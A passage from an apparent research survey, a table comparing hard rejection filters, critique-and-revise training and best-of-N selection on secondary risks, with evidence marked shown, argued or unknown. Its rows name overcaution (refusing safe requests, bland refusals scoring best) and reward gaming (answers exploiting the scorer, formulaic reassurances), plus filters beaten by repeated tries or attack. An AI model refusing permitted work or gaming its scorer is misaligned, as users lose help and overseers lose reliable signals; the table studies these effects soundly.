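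The table below therefore combines evidence from separate studies. "Shown" means an experiment measured the effect for that approach. "Argued" means the effect follows from how the approach works or from experiments on a related method. "Unknown" means there is too little evidence to say.

| Secondary risk | Hard rejection filter | Critique-and-revise training | Best-of-N selection |
|---|---|---|---|
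| Refusing safe requests | Shown: depends strongly on the threshold | Argued: may explain some lost helpfulness | Argued: a bland refusal often has the lowest harm score |
| More severe failures at the same unsafe rate | Unknown | Unknown: results for related training are mixed | Unknown |
| Failure after repeated tries | Argued: every new draft may pass | Argued: shown for other safety-trained models | Argued: failures concentrate on hard prompts |
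| Less safety after further training of the generator | Argued: more unsafe drafts reach the classifier | Argued: shown for other safety training | Argued: fewer safe candidates to choose from |
| Loss of protection when someone switches off the safeguard | Argued: immediate and complete | Argued: no switch, but further training can erode it | Argued: immediate and complete |
| Worse service for some dialects or languages | Shown: in guard models and prompt filters | Argued: shown for fine-tuning on non-toxic text | Shown: in GPT-2, with ten candidates |
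| Favouring answers that exploit the scorer's mistakes | Shown: when people attack the filter | Shown: formulaic reassurances after over-training | Shown: unsafe winners can increase with N |
| Delay for the user | Shown: from slight to severe | Argued: none, since no extra check runs | Shown: more than 40 seconds for ten answers in one test |
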